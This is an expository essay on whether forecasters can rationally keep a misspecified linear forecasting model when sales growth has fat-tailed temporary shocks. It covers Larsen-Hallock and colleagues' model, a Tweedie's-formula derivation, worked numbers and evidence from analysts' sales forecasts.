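# Can it be rational to keep a wrong forecasting model? Dogmatic priors and slow learning under fat tails and non-linearity

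## The forecaster who re-estimates but never changes the model

Economic forecasters who use statistical models choose a type of model and use past data to estimate the numbers in it. Many re-estimate the numbers every year but almost never reconsider the type of model. Statisticians, and economists who study how people form expectations about future prices, sales or growth, ask whether this habit is reasonable when the type of model is wrong. One defence is that, where extreme events are common, the true structure takes so long to learn that a forecaster may as well keep the simple model she has.

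Suppose an analyst forecasts a firm's yearly sales growth as a weighted sum of its growth in the previous two years. When the firm publishes its results each year, she adds the new figure to her data and recalculates the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of past squared errors. A year of extreme growth or decline shifts the weights a little, but she never asks whether a weighted sum is the right kind of rule.

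Economists have modelled people like her for decades and call the approach adaptive learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent has a forecasting formula of fixed form (the "perceived law of motion") and updates only its coefficients as data arrive. In *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, Eusepi and Preston (2023) argue that such models are as much about bringing people's expectations closer to the rational ideal as about moving them away from it.

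### Models, shocks and tails

The data-generating process is the true mechanism that produces the numbers being forecast, including any randomness. Suppose a firm's growth next year equals 2 percentage points plus half of this year's growth, plus or minus 3 points depending on a fair coin toss. After a year of 6% growth, the next year brings either 8% or 2%. Someone who knew the whole process but couldn't predict the coin toss would forecast 5% and still miss by 3 points every time.

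A model family is a set of models that share a form and differ only in their parameter values. The analyst's family is the autoregression with two lags, or AR(2). In general an AR(p) forecasts the next value from the last p values:

$$F_t g_{t+1} = m + \beta_1 (g_t - m) + \dots + \beta_p (g_{t-p+1} - m)$$

Here $g_t$ is growth in year t, $F_t g_{t+1}$ is the forecast made in year t for the year after, m is average growth and the β's are the weights. With an average of 4% and weights of 0.4 and 0.2, growth of 10% this year and 5% last year gives a forecast of 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6%. If next spring's refit lowers the larger weight to 0.35, the same history gives 6.3%. The analyst has a new model but the same family. (The coin-toss process is an AR(1) with an average of 4% and a weight of 0.5, so her family happens to contain it.)

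A model is misspecified when no values of its parameters make it match the true process. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) uses the example of an investor who assumes that asset returns follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and estimates only its means, variances and covariances. If the returns follow some other distribution, she can estimate those quantities perfectly and still be wrong about how often markets crash.

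Crashes are where the Gaussian assumption does worst. A Gaussian shock exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 draws and six standard deviations about once in 500 million. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, an online lecture, makes the point by simulation: a million Gaussian draws include no very large or very small values at all. A distribution has fat tails when extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. In many such cases the probability of a shock larger than x falls roughly as a power of x,

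$$P(|g| > x) \approx C x^{-\nu}$$

where ν is the tail exponent and a lower ν means fatter tails. Doubling the size of the shock divides its probability by $2^\nu$, which is 4 for an exponent of 2 and 16 for an exponent of 4. For the sales growth of listed firms, de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, put the exponent at about 2.7. So if one year in 100 brings a shock above three standard deviations, about one in 650 brings a shock above six.

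The conditional average is the average outcome given what the forecaster has already seen. It is the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, so she should aim for it. In the coin-toss process the conditional average is linear, because each extra point of growth this year adds half a point to expected growth next year, however high growth already is. For a different firm, it could be non-linear. Suppose that after a year of growth 6 points above normal, the firm's growth the next year is on average 3 points above normal, but after a year 20 points above normal, perhaps because of one enormous order, it is on average just normal. An AR(1) has only one weight, so it cannot fit both the moderate years, which need a weight of 0.5, and the extreme years, which need a weight of 0.

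### Errors, revisions and the sign of a slope

How would an outsider tell that a forecaster is using the wrong rule? Economists usually look at whether her revisions predict her errors. Suppose that in spring 2024 the analyst forecasts 5% growth for 2025. A year later, after strong results, she raises the forecast to 8%, a revision of +3 points. If growth then comes in at 9.5%, her error (outcome minus forecast) is +1.5. With many such pairs one can estimate

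$$g_{t+1} - F_t g_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta\,(F_t g_{t+1} - F_{t-1} g_{t+1}) + \epsilon_{t+1}$$

where the left side is the error, the bracket is the revision and the last term is noise. She knew her own revision when she made the forecast, so if she used all her information well it should not help to predict the error, and β should be zero. A β of 0.5 means that each point of revision tends to leave half a point of error in the same direction. She raised her forecast by 3 points when 4.5 would have been right, which is underreaction. A β of −0.5 means that she should have raised it by only 1.5 points, which is overreaction.

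The regression comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, and their derivation shows why a positive slope need not mean that anyone is foolish. Suppose that each period a random share λ of forecasters receive no news and keep their old forecast, while the rest adopt the fully informed forecast $E_t$. The average forecast is then $F_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda F_{t-1}$, and rearranging gives

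$$E_t - F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The outcome differs from $E_t$ only by an unpredictable surprise, so the regression slope is λ/(1−λ). If half the forecasters miss the news, the average forecast moves half as far as it should and the slope is 1. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. In this model, that implies about 55% of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter, even though each is rational given what she knows.

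Averages can mislead in the other direction too. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts of 16 macroeconomic and financial variables. For most variables, the average forecast underreacted while the typical individual overreacted. This happens, they argue, because each forecaster responds too strongly to her own news and not at all to everybody else's. A wrong model could also produce predictable errors without any overreaction to news, as they grant, so the slope does not identify the cause of the errors.

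### Where the defence comes from

A single slope also implies that forecasters treat large and small news alike. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, dropped that assumption and found, in 63,601 analyst forecasts of company revenue growth, underreaction after moderate revisions and overreaction after very large ones. To explain this pattern, they proposed a model in which one-off shocks have fat tails, but forecasters believe the process is an AR(p) and refit it each year by ordinary least squares on all the data so far.

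In their fullest statement of the defence, they call the forecasters' prior (the initial belief about which models could be true) "dogmatic", meaning that the forecasters will re-estimate the parameters but will not explore anything outside the AR(p) family. "One foundation" for this, they write, is that "learning is extremely slow in non-Gaussian, non-linear environments", so the prior about the model takes many periods to change. They support this by citing Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020) on beliefs after crises and Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) on learning about the long run.

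The defence in the modelling section is that one sentence, with two citations and no proof. The paper's introduction twice gives the same reason, that complex processes are hard to learn, just as briefly and with the same two citations. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues do not calculate how long their forecasters would need to discover the fat tails. Their results don't depend on this, because they require only that forecasters use a linear rule, for whatever reason. They also mention a rival reason, that people prefer simple rules because complicated ones take too much effort. The match between their model and the analysts' errors is therefore evidence that analysts behave as if they used a linear rule, but not that slow learning is the reason.

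Slow learning also doesn't fully justify assuming that the forecaster never leaves her family of models, because a belief that takes many periods to change still changes eventually.

### The defence as an argument

Spelled out in full, the defence has four steps:

1. The true process has fat tails, so the best forecast is non-linear.
2. Data reveal this structure only slowly.
3. In the meantime, the fixed family forecasts about as well as anything attainable.
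4. Keeping the fixed family is therefore rational.

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues assert only the first two. They describe their forecasters as boundedly rational people who make predictable mistakes, so the conclusion in step 4 goes further than they do. But anyone who wants to argue that slow learning excuses the habit, and doesn't just explain it, needs that conclusion.

Fat tails alone are not enough for step 1. If a fat-tailed shock that averages zero replaces the coin in the coin-toss process, the conditional average is still 2 points plus half of this year's growth, which is a straight line. It becomes a curve when growth combines a lasting component with one-off shocks, the forecaster cannot tell them apart, and the one-off shocks have the fatter tails. An extreme year is then probably due to a one-off shock. If both parts are Gaussian, the best forecast is the Kalman filter, which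 is linear in past data, so a fitted autoregression can approximate it closely.

"Slowly" in step 2 doesn't specify which data the forecaster can use. An analyst who studies one firm gets one observation a year and may never see enough extreme years to notice a bend. The researchers saw it because they pooled tens of thousands of observations from many firms. Nothing obvious stops an analyst at a large bank from doing the same, although she would have to assume that other firms resemble the one she studies.

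For step 3, de Silva and colleagues (2025) calculate that, in their estimated model of sales growth, forecasters who ignore fat tails and use the Kalman filter have a mean squared error only 1.2% higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true process. This small difference makes the filter look like a sensible default, though it may not reassure someone who cares mainly about extreme years, because mean squared error averages over all years.

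The move from step 3 to step 4 also has a weakness. Forecasting well is a reason to use a rule, which is different from a reason to believe it is true. An analyst could suspect fat tails but keep using her AR(2) for now because she thinks she has too little data to model them. She would make the same forecasts as the dogmatic analyst but be ready to switch when more data came in.

### Three standards of rationality

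Whether step 4 holds also depends on what "rational" means, and economists use at least three standards that bear on the analyst.

The strictest is rational expectations, under which forecasts equal the true conditional average. To meet it, a forecaster must know the data-generating process or forecast as if she did. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, adopt the economist Thomas Sargent's wording, that outcomes "do not differ systematically" from what people expected. If the true conditional average is curved and the analyst forecasts with a straight line, outcomes do differ systematically from her forecasts, and Larsen-Hallock and colleagues accept that their forecasters do not have rational expectations. Such a failure is hard to prove from real data, because a researcher who fits the error-revision regression to fifty years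 of forecasts is using outcomes that nobody could have known in year ten. Eva and Winkler therefore test whether the regression would have improved forecasts in real time, and they find that for many of the biases in the literature it would have made them worse.

Bayesian coherence, by contrast, requires a forecaster to update her beliefs by the rules of probability, but does not require her initial beliefs to include the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies an agent who updates correctly although her prior leaves out the true distribution. A dogmatic prior, which gives zero probability to everything outside one family, is an extreme case. A coherent forecaster's errors can also look predictable when her prior does include the truth. Eva and Winkler note that this can last a very long time if she has strong priors about the long run.

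The third standard, best attainable accuracy, compares the forecaster's accuracy with what she could have achieved given the data, time and computing available when she made the forecast. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, built such a benchmark with a machine-learning algorithm that processes hundreds of series and uses only information that survey respondents could have had before their deadline. From 2013 to 2018, the median professional forecast of US inflation was 37% less accurate than the machine's, and the median forecast of economic growth was 18% less accurate. In the Great Recession, however, the machine's errors were about as large as the professionals'. A forecaster who missed that recession was wrong, but by this standard the size of her error does not by itself count against her. *Bias Tracker*, a web page, publishes updated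 versions of the machine's forecasts, now produced with a recurrent neural network.

The same analyst can meet one standard of rationality and fail another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster who knew the true process would have an average squared error of 100, that the refitted AR(2) has an error of 101, and that the best flexible model anyone could estimate from thirty years of one firm's data has an error of 104. The analyst falls short of rational expectations, because someone who knew the process could predict part of her errors, but she meets the standard of attainable accuracy, because no method available to her does better. If she instead had data on ten thousand similar firms, and this reduced the flexible model's error to 100.2, she would fail on accuracy as well by keeping the AR(2), yet with a dogmatic prior she could still be perfectly coherent. It is an open question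 which of the two situations real sales analysts are in.

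## How a linear rule errs when temporary shocks have fat tails

When a firm has an extreme year, forecasters can't tell from the sales figure alone how much of the growth will last. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues build their model of sales growth on this ambiguity, and their forecasters' predictable errors all come from how a linear rule handles it.

### Two parts, one visible number

Let $g_t$ be a firm's growth in year t, measured as a deviation from its long-run average. The model consists of two equations:

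$$g_t = g^*_t + \sigma_\epsilon\,\epsilon_t$$

$$g^*_t = \rho\, g^*_{t-1} + \sigma_u\, u_t$$

Each year, the persistent component g\* keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value and receives a Gaussian shock u. The temporary shock ε lasts only one year and has fat tails with exponent ν. Both shocks have a variance of one, so the σ's set their sizes. The forecaster observes only g, the sum of the persistent component and the scaled temporary shock.

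Only g\* connects one year to the next, so the best forecast of next year's growth is ρ times her best guess of this year's g\*. Both equations are linear, and the best forecast would be a straight line if she could see g\*, so any bend in it must come from her guess of g\*.

The guess is non-linear because extreme values are much more common in the temporary component than in the persistent one. The 2025 estimates are ρ = 0.53, ν = 2.53, σ_u = 0.63 and σ_ε = 1.33, in units that adjust for each firm's own volatility. They imply that the persistent component has a standard deviation of $\sigma_u/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 0.74 (this text's calculation). It would have to be more than 13 standard deviations from its average to produce growth of 10 by itself, which effectively never happens. A temporary shock of at least 10, up or down, comes about once in 800 years. A forecaster who sees growth of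 10 can therefore be almost sure that nearly all of it is temporary.

When growth is 1, it is much harder to tell how much of it is persistent. In absolute value, half of all temporary shocks are below 0.48 and half of all persistent deviations are below 0.50, so the two parts are about equally large in ordinary years. Her best guess is that 0.52 of the 1 is persistent, and she should expect about half of that to carry over into next year.

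She can't be confident either way about an observation that is between ordinary and extreme. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes the same uncertainty in regressions with heavy-tailed errors. An observation loses influence gradually as it moves away from the rest of the data, and observations at a moderate distance fall into a "grey zone" where they might or might not be outliers.

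Suppose instead that the persistent component had the fat tails and the temporary shock were Gaussian, with the same variances as before. A linear rule would then underreact to extreme years. Growth of 10 would almost certainly reflect a lasting change, and the best forecast for the next year would be about 5, but the linear rule would forecast only about 1.3. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues require the temporary shock to have the fatter tails because otherwise the model could not reproduce how extreme growth fades in their data.

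### Deriving the curve

When ε has fat tails, there is no simple expression for the best guess of g\*, but Tweedie's formula lets us calculate it from the distribution of observed growth. Hansen and Tong (2026), in *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating*, stress that the formula applies to any sum of two independent parts as long as one is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the other. Here the Gaussian part is g\*.

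Write φ for the density of g\*, k for the density of the temporary part $z = \sigma_\epsilon \epsilon$, and h for the density of growth. Growth equals g when the temporary part is z and the persistent part makes up the rest, so

$$h(g) = \int \varphi(g-z)\,k(z)\,dz$$

A Gaussian density with mean zero and variance $\sigma_{g^*}^2$ has the derivative $\varphi'(x) = -(x/\sigma_{g^*}^2)\,\varphi(x)$. Differentiating h therefore puts a factor of (g − z), the persistent part, inside the integral:

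$$h'(g) = -\frac{1}{\sigma_{g^*}^2}\int (g-z)\,\varphi(g-z)\,k(z)\,dz = -\frac{1}{\sigma_{g^*}^2}\,h(g)\,E(g^*_t \mid g_t = g)$$

Dividing by h(g) turns the left side into the slope of the log density. Solving for the guess and multiplying by ρ gives the formula in the 2025 version of the model:

$$E(g_{t+1}\mid g_t) = -\rho\,\sigma_{g^*}^2\,\frac{d}{dg}\log h(g_t)$$

(The statistician Herbert Robbins credited the formula to M. C. K. Tweedie in 1956. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, report a chain of references going back to 1926 and a suggestion that it should bear Eddington's name.)

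The forecast thus depends on how steeply the log density falls at the observed value. Near the centre, the density of growth looks roughly Gaussian. Its logarithm is about $-g^2/2v$ for some variance v, and the forecast is

$$E(g_{t+1}\mid g_t) \approx \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{g^*}^2}{v}\,g_t$$

which rises in proportion to the observation. In the tails the density follows a power law. If the probability of exceeding g falls as $g^{-\nu}$, the density falls as $g^{-(\nu+1)}$, and the forecast is

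$$E(g_{t+1}\mid g_t) \approx \rho\,\sigma_{g^*}^2\,\frac{\nu+1}{g_t}$$

which shrinks as the observation grows. (Larsen-Hallock and colleagues write ν where a Student-t density needs ν + 1. This changes the height of the tail but not its shape.) Together the two pieces make an S lying on its side. The forecast rises through the middle, peaks, and then sinks back towards the average, with the mirror image for negative growth. Statisticians call such a rule "redescending", and Hansen and Tong note that one also appears when the non-Gaussian part follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no variance.

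Datta and Polson prove that if the sum of a Gaussian variable and an independent second variable has a quadratic log density, the second variable must also be Gaussian, or constant. In this model, the best forecast is linear only if the log density is quadratic. So any random temporary shock that isn't Gaussian, whether its tails are fat or thin, makes the best forecast nonlinear. Datta and Polson also prove that the log density can never be a polynomial of degree three or higher. An analyst who added squared and cubed growth to her regression might approximate the true conditional average more closely over some range, but no regression of that form would equal it everywhere.

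### A worked example

The 2025 estimates make it possible to compare the best forecast from one observation with the best straight line. The figures here are again this text's own calculation, and they depend on how one scales the temporary shock. A textbook Student-t variable with 2.53 degrees of freedom has a variance of 4.75, but Larsen-Hallock and colleagues set the variance of ε to one, so the variable must shrink to match. The variance of growth is then

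$$\sigma_g^2 = \sigma_{g^*}^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2 = 0.55 + 1.76 = 2.31$$

and the best linear rule has the slope

$$b = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{g^*}^2}{\sigma_g^2} = 0.53 \times \frac{0.55}{2.31} \approx 0.13$$

Without the rescaling, b would be only 0.03.

| Growth this year | Best guess of the persistent part | Best forecast for next year | Best linear forecast | Best minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
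| 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.13 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.63 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.27 | −1.16 |

When growth is near zero, the best forecast rises by 0.29 for each unit of growth, more than twice as fast as the linear forecast. It peaks at about 0.44 when growth is 2.2, drops below the linear forecast when growth is just over 3, and keeps falling. When growth is 10, the best forecast is about 0.1 and the linear forecast is about 1.3. If one unit is 5 percentage points for the analyst's firm, then after a year of growth 50 points above normal, she expects growth the next year to be about 6 points above normal, when the best forecast is half a point above.

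The approximation for the centre has the same form as the formula for b, but it gives a steeper slope because it uses a smaller variance. Growth has an overall standard deviation of 1.52, while the middle of its distribution is shaped like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.0. A few enormous shocks account for much of the overall variance. The linear rule uses the overall variance every year, so it treats ordinary news as noisier than it is.

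### Why the line must err in both directions

Suppose the analyst fits a line to unlimited data from this process. Least squares chooses the slope at which her errors have no remaining correlation with the observations:

$$E\big[g_t\,(g_{t+1} - b\,g_t)\big] = 0$$

For positive growth, the line cannot lie below the curve everywhere, because then this average would be positive and a steeper line would do better. It cannot lie above the curve everywhere either. It has to lie on one side of the curve in the middle and on the other side in the tails, so that the weighted errors cancel.

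A few extreme years have a lot of influence because least squares weights each forecast error by the growth that preceded it. After growth of 10 the line is 1.16 too high, so the weighted error is 11.6. After growth of 1 the line is 0.15 too low, so the weighted error is 0.15. One year at 10 therefore offsets nearly 80 years at 1. In the estimated model, only about 3% of years lie beyond the points where the curve and the line cross. The linear forecaster responds too weakly to her latest observation in the other 97% or so, which reduces her overreaction in those extreme years.

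If slopes are estimated in separate groups of observations, overreaction will appear to start before growth reaches 3. The gap between the curve and the line is widest when growth is about 1.7. Beyond this point, larger growth goes with a smaller error, so the estimated slope within a group would be negative even though the forecast is still too low on average until growth reaches 3. Growth is above 1.7 or below −1.7 in about 15% of years.

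### Two forecasters with nearly the same rule

The 2022 and 2025 versions of the model share this data-generating process but describe the forecaster differently. In the 2022 version, she is the analyst from the previous section, who refits an AR(p) model, knows none of the true parameters and never considers hidden components.

The 2025 forecaster knows much more. She knows that growth has a persistent and a temporary part, and she knows ρ and the size of both shocks. Her one mistake is to believe that the temporary shock is Gaussian. Given that belief, her best rule is the Kalman filter, which in steady state is

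$$F_t g_{t+1} = \rho\,\big[F_{t-1}g_t + K\,(g_t - F_{t-1}g_t)\big]$$

She adds a fraction K of the surprise to last year's forecast to get her new estimate of the persistent part, then multiplies that estimate by ρ, the fraction of the persistent part that survives into next year. K, known as the Kalman gain, is the share of her total uncertainty about growth that comes from the persistent part. Before she sees this year's figure, she assigns a variance of 0.51 to the persistent part and 1.76 to the temporary shock, so K = 0.51/(0.51 + 1.76) ≈ 0.22.

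Her forecast for next year therefore moves by ρK ≈ 0.12 for each unit of surprise, whether the surprise is 0.5 or 10. She knows the average size of temporary shocks but underestimates how much their size varies. She expects half of them to be smaller than 0.89, but half are actually smaller than 0.48. As a result, she adjusts her forecast too little after ordinary surprises and too much after extreme ones.

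Despite their different beliefs, the two forecasters end up with nearly the same rule. The Kalman filter puts weights of about 0.119, 0.049, 0.020 and 0.008 on the last four years of growth, so an AR(2) or AR(3) can reproduce it almost exactly. Least squares also finds those weights if it has enough data, because the best linear weights depend only on the variances and covariances of growth. These are the same whether the temporary shock is fat-tailed or Gaussian with the same variance.

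With little data the two can differ a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2022 forecaster uses an AR(1), knows the average, and has 30 ordinary years whose squared growth rates sum to 36. Her estimated weight is 0.25. After an average year comes a year of 10, and she forecasts 2.5. Growth the next year is 0. When she refits, the new pair of years adds 100 to the sum of squares and nothing to the sum of products, so her weight drops from 0.25 to 9/136, or about 0.07. She has overreacted to the extreme year and will underreact to every ordinary year until more data dilute its effect. The 2025 forecaster would have kept her response at 0.12 throughout.

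The versions also differ in how fat the tails can be. The 2025 forecaster needs a finite variance to calculate K, so the tail exponent must be above 2. The 2022 simulations include an exponent of 1.6, which makes the variance infinite. They can do this because least squares gives an estimate for any finite sample.

### The sign of the error after small and large revisions

For the Kalman forecaster, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues prove two results about forecast revisions. One concerns very large revisions:

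$$E(\text{error}_{t+1}\mid \text{revision}_t) \;\to\; -C \times \text{revision}_t \quad \text{as } |\text{revision}_t| \to \infty$$

where C is a positive constant. After a huge upward revision, growth falls short of the forecast on average, and the shortfall is proportional to the revision. With the 2025 estimates, C comes to about 0.98 by this text's own calculation, so nearly the whole revision was a mistake. The reason is that a huge revision almost always follows a huge temporary shock in the same year, which tells the forecaster nothing about the next. (C falls slightly short of 1 because a large revision occasionally has another cause. After an exceptionally large shock, the forecaster is still lowering an inflated forecast a year later, and in that case she lowers it too little.)

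The other result concerns small revisions. There is some size R > 0 for which

$$E(\text{error}_{t+1}\times \text{revision}_t \,\big|\, |\text{revision}_t| < R) > 0$$

so that, on average, she underreacts when her revisions are smaller than R. This follows from the same balancing as in the fitted line. The Kalman filter with the right variances is the best linear rule, so its errors are uncorrelated with revisions overall. If the product of error and revision is negative on average for large revisions, it must be positive on average for the rest.

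The usual test, a regression of forecast errors on revisions, has a true slope of zero when it is run on all of this forecaster's revisions at once. An economist who ran only that regression would conclude that the forecaster uses her information well. But someone who knew the process could predict the direction of her errors after both small and large revisions. To detect the mistake, the economist must let the slope vary with the size of the revision.

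This pattern should also appear in lagged errors. Apart from any change in the weights from refitting, a linear forecaster revises her forecast by a fixed multiple of her latest surprise, which is her previous forecast error. So the model also predicts that a moderate error tends to be followed by another of the same sign, and a very large error by one of the opposite sign.

The predictability of these errors depends on fat tails. If the temporary shock is Gaussian, the Kalman filter is the rational forecast, so its revisions don't predict its errors, whatever their size. In the 2022 simulations, the refitted autoregression's errors are nearly zero on average after revisions of every size when the shocks are Gaussian, and they become more predictable as the tails get fatter.

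### Certainty that should depend on the news

The linear forecaster also misjudges how much she has learned. In the worked example with the one-observation rule, her standard deviation for the persistent part starts at 0.74, and she believes any observation reduces it to 0.65. Under the true process, an observation near zero reduces it to about 0.50, while an observation of 10 leaves it at about 0.75. A forecaster who knows the true process therefore learns almost nothing about the firm's underlying growth from a year of extraordinary growth, and can even become slightly less certain than before.

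Larsen-Hallock and colleagues derive the same point for next year's growth:

$$\mathrm{var}(g_{t+1}\mid g_t) = \sigma_g^2 + \rho^2\sigma_{g^*}^4\,\frac{d^2}{dg^2}\log h(g_t)$$

An observation in the centre reduces uncertainty, because the log density bends downwards there and the last term is negative. An observation in the tails increases uncertainty, because the log density bends upwards. They connect this to laboratory studies in which people underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones. Here, moderate growth is a strong signal about the future and extreme growth is a weak one, so a forecaster who ignores fat tails will appear to ignore signal strength. This makes it harder to tell from forecasts alone whether people hold a wrong model or process signals badly.

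A forecaster can repair most of the damage without a complicated model. In an appendix, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues let the Kalman gain shrink as the surprise gets larger:

$$K_t = K\,\frac{\gamma_0}{1+\exp(|g_t - F_{t-1}g_t| - \gamma_1)}$$

where γ₀ scales the response and γ₁ sets the size of surprise at which she begins to discount the news heavily. In their simulations, the forecasts from this rule match the rational forecasts almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, against 0.625 for the ordinary Kalman filter. Statisticians have also had a general method of this kind for over a decade. Their score-driven models update a forecast using the slope of the log density of the latest observation, and with a Student-t density this automatically dampens extreme values. Hansen and Tong show that such updates approximate Bayesian ones when the forecaster is already fairly sure of the quantity she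 is tracking.

The dogmatic forecaster's family therefore leaves out a rule with only two more parameters than the Kalman filter. But to estimate γ₁, she would need to see what happens after large surprises, and a single firm has few of them.

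## What sales forecasts and a forecasting experiment show

Extreme years are rare for any one firm, so Larsen-Hallock and colleagues studied how forecasters respond to them across thousands of firms. They used IBES, a database of analysts' forecasts for listed companies in many countries. Their 2022 paper covers 63,601 forecasts of sales growth, and the 2025 version covers about 122,000 yearly observations from 2000 to 2023.

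They use consensus forecasts, which combine the views of the analysts who follow a firm, and measure them after the firm publishes its annual results.

### Three facts about sales growth

Errors rise with revisions between the 10th and 90th percentiles of revisions, so analysts underreact there. In the lowest and highest tenths, errors fall as revisions rise, so analysts overreact. Earlier studies of company forecasts had at most a few tens of thousands of observations, too few to see what happens in the tails.

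The other two facts are that growth itself has fat tails, with the exponent of about 2.7 given earlier, and that extreme growth tends not to last. In the 2022 data, after a year of moderately high growth, each extra point of growth goes with about 0.3 points more the next year. After very high growth, the relationship is flat or slightly negative. After very low growth, it is strongly negative, so lower growth in one year goes with higher growth in the next.

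That last result is slightly stronger than the model predicts. In the model, expected growth after a terrible year climbs back towards the firm's average but never above it. A firm that loses a year's sales to a strike and then regains them would grow much faster than average in the second year. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues also acknowledge that firms that collapse and disappear have no growth figure for the following year. The rebound among the survivors therefore overstates what an analyst should have expected beforehand.

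In 2025, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in US and foreign firms, in raw and percentage growth, in forecasts of earnings relative to share prices, and in individual analysts' forecasts. The pattern remains after they adjust for economy-wide changes in average growth and volatility, so it does not come from a few unusual years such as 2009.

### Could volatile firms create the pattern?

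Pooled growth rates could look fat-tailed even if every firm had Gaussian shocks, because if some firms were much more volatile than others, they would account for most of the extreme years. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues tested this in 2022 by dividing each firm's growth by its mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the firm's growth from its mean. The rescaled growth rates still have much fatter tails than a Gaussian distribution, and a Student-t distribution fits them almost perfectly. The test is demanding because an extreme year also raises the firm's measured volatility, which shrinks that year's rescaled value.

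A footnote in the 2022 paper raises a subtler version of the objection, in which analysts apply one rule to all firms. Suppose all shocks are Gaussian, and the persistent component of growth has a variance of 1 and ρ = 0.5 at every firm. Half the firms are calm, with a temporary shock of variance 1, and half are volatile, with a temporary shock of variance 9. For each point of growth, the forecast should rise by 0.25 points for a calm firm and 0.05 for a volatile one, but a single line fitted to all firms has a slope of 0.083. That slope is too steep for the volatile firms, which produce almost all extreme growth, and too shallow for the calm firms, which produce most ordinary growth. Analysts who used it would underreact to ordinary news and overreact to extreme news, even though no shocks are fat-tailed.

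Larsen-Hallock and colleagues set this account aside because rescaled growth is far from Gaussian. A more direct argument against it is that the S-shape in their data remains after each firm's errors and revisions are divided by its own volatility. In the example, this rescaling would turn the S-shape into an almost straight line, because calm and volatile firms would then be about equally common at every size of revision.

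Rescaling can't rule out that a firm's volatility changes over time. If it changes unpredictably from year to year, this is hardly a rival explanation, because a Student-t shock is mathematically equivalent to a Gaussian shock with a randomly drawn variance. But if a firm becomes less volatile as it ages, an analyst could know in advance which years will be noisier. The best forecast would then depend on both the firm's age and the size of the news, and the fixed-volatility model would be wrong about how analysts could have improved their forecasts.

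Recording errors are another possible source of the tails. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) point out that the same forecast appears on both sides of the error-revision regression. If someone enters a forecast of 7% as 70%, the database shows a large upward revision followed by a large shortfall, which looks like overreaction. A few such mistakes could dominate the extreme revisions.

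The 2022 paper also reports a pattern much less open to this problem. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues compared each year's forecast error with the previous year's. The two errors share no recorded number, because each is calculated from a different year's sales and the forecast of those sales made a year earlier. Moderate errors tend to precede errors of the same sign, and the relationship reverses for very large errors, as the model predicts.

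Managers' forecasts of their own companies' sales offer a partial check from outside IBES. In *Quantifying Qualitative Survey Data*, Botsis, Görtz and Sakellaris (2021) combined firms' survey answers about future sales with the sales later shown in their accounts. They found that only large errors are predictable and correlated from one year to the next. This supports the idea that extreme years are different, but it doesn't confirm the underreaction to ordinary news. The disagreement may be small. If forecasters only partly ignore fat tails, the predictable part of an ordinary error is tiny, and a smaller dataset could easily miss it.

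### How much do analysts ignore fat tails?

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues first estimated the process for sales growth from the growth data alone, then compared its implications with analysts' forecasts. A forecaster who uses the Kalman filter and fully ignores fat tails makes the same kind of errors as real analysts, but the pattern is much stronger.

They therefore let the forecast be a weighted average,

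$$F^{w}_t g_{t+1} = w\,F_t g_{t+1} + (1-w)\,E_t g_{t+1}$$

where $F_t$ is the Kalman forecast, $E_t$ is the rational forecast and w is the weight on the Gaussian rule. The best fit is w = 0.29, with a standard error of 0.023. The fitted forecasts are thus closer to the rational forecast than to the Gaussian one, although they are clearly not equal to it.

In the worked example with one observation, the linear forecast after growth of 10 was 1.27 and the best forecast was 0.11. A forecaster with w = 0.29 would forecast 0.38 after growth of 2, 0.34 after growth of 5 and 0.45 after growth of 10. Her forecast hardly changes, while a linear forecast would be five times as high after growth of 10 as after growth of 2. No autoregression can produce such a flat response.

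So if the model of sales growth is right, analysts as a group do not have the dogmatic prior described in 2022. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues no longer describe them that way. They write in their 2025 abstract that forecasters "fail to recognize [the non-Gaussian process] fully". In their current account, people start from the Kalman filter as a simple default and adjust towards the rational forecast, but not far enough.

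The estimate of 0.29 is an average that very different groups of analysts could produce. Every analyst might discount extreme growth by somewhat too little, or 29% might follow the Gaussian rule rigidly while the other 71% forecast perfectly. The consensus would be the same in both cases. The S-shape also appears in individual forecasts, but that alone does not establish how the mistake is spread among analysts, some of whom could still be dogmatic.

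Analysts also know more than past growth rates. Suppose a firm's sales jump 50% because it bought a competitor. An analyst who reads the annual report knows that the purchase won't happen again next year, so she can discount the jump even if she knows nothing about fat tails. The model doesn't include this information, so her forecast would look as if she partly understood the distribution of shocks. The weight of 0.71 on the rational forecast may therefore overstate how much analysts know about the process itself.

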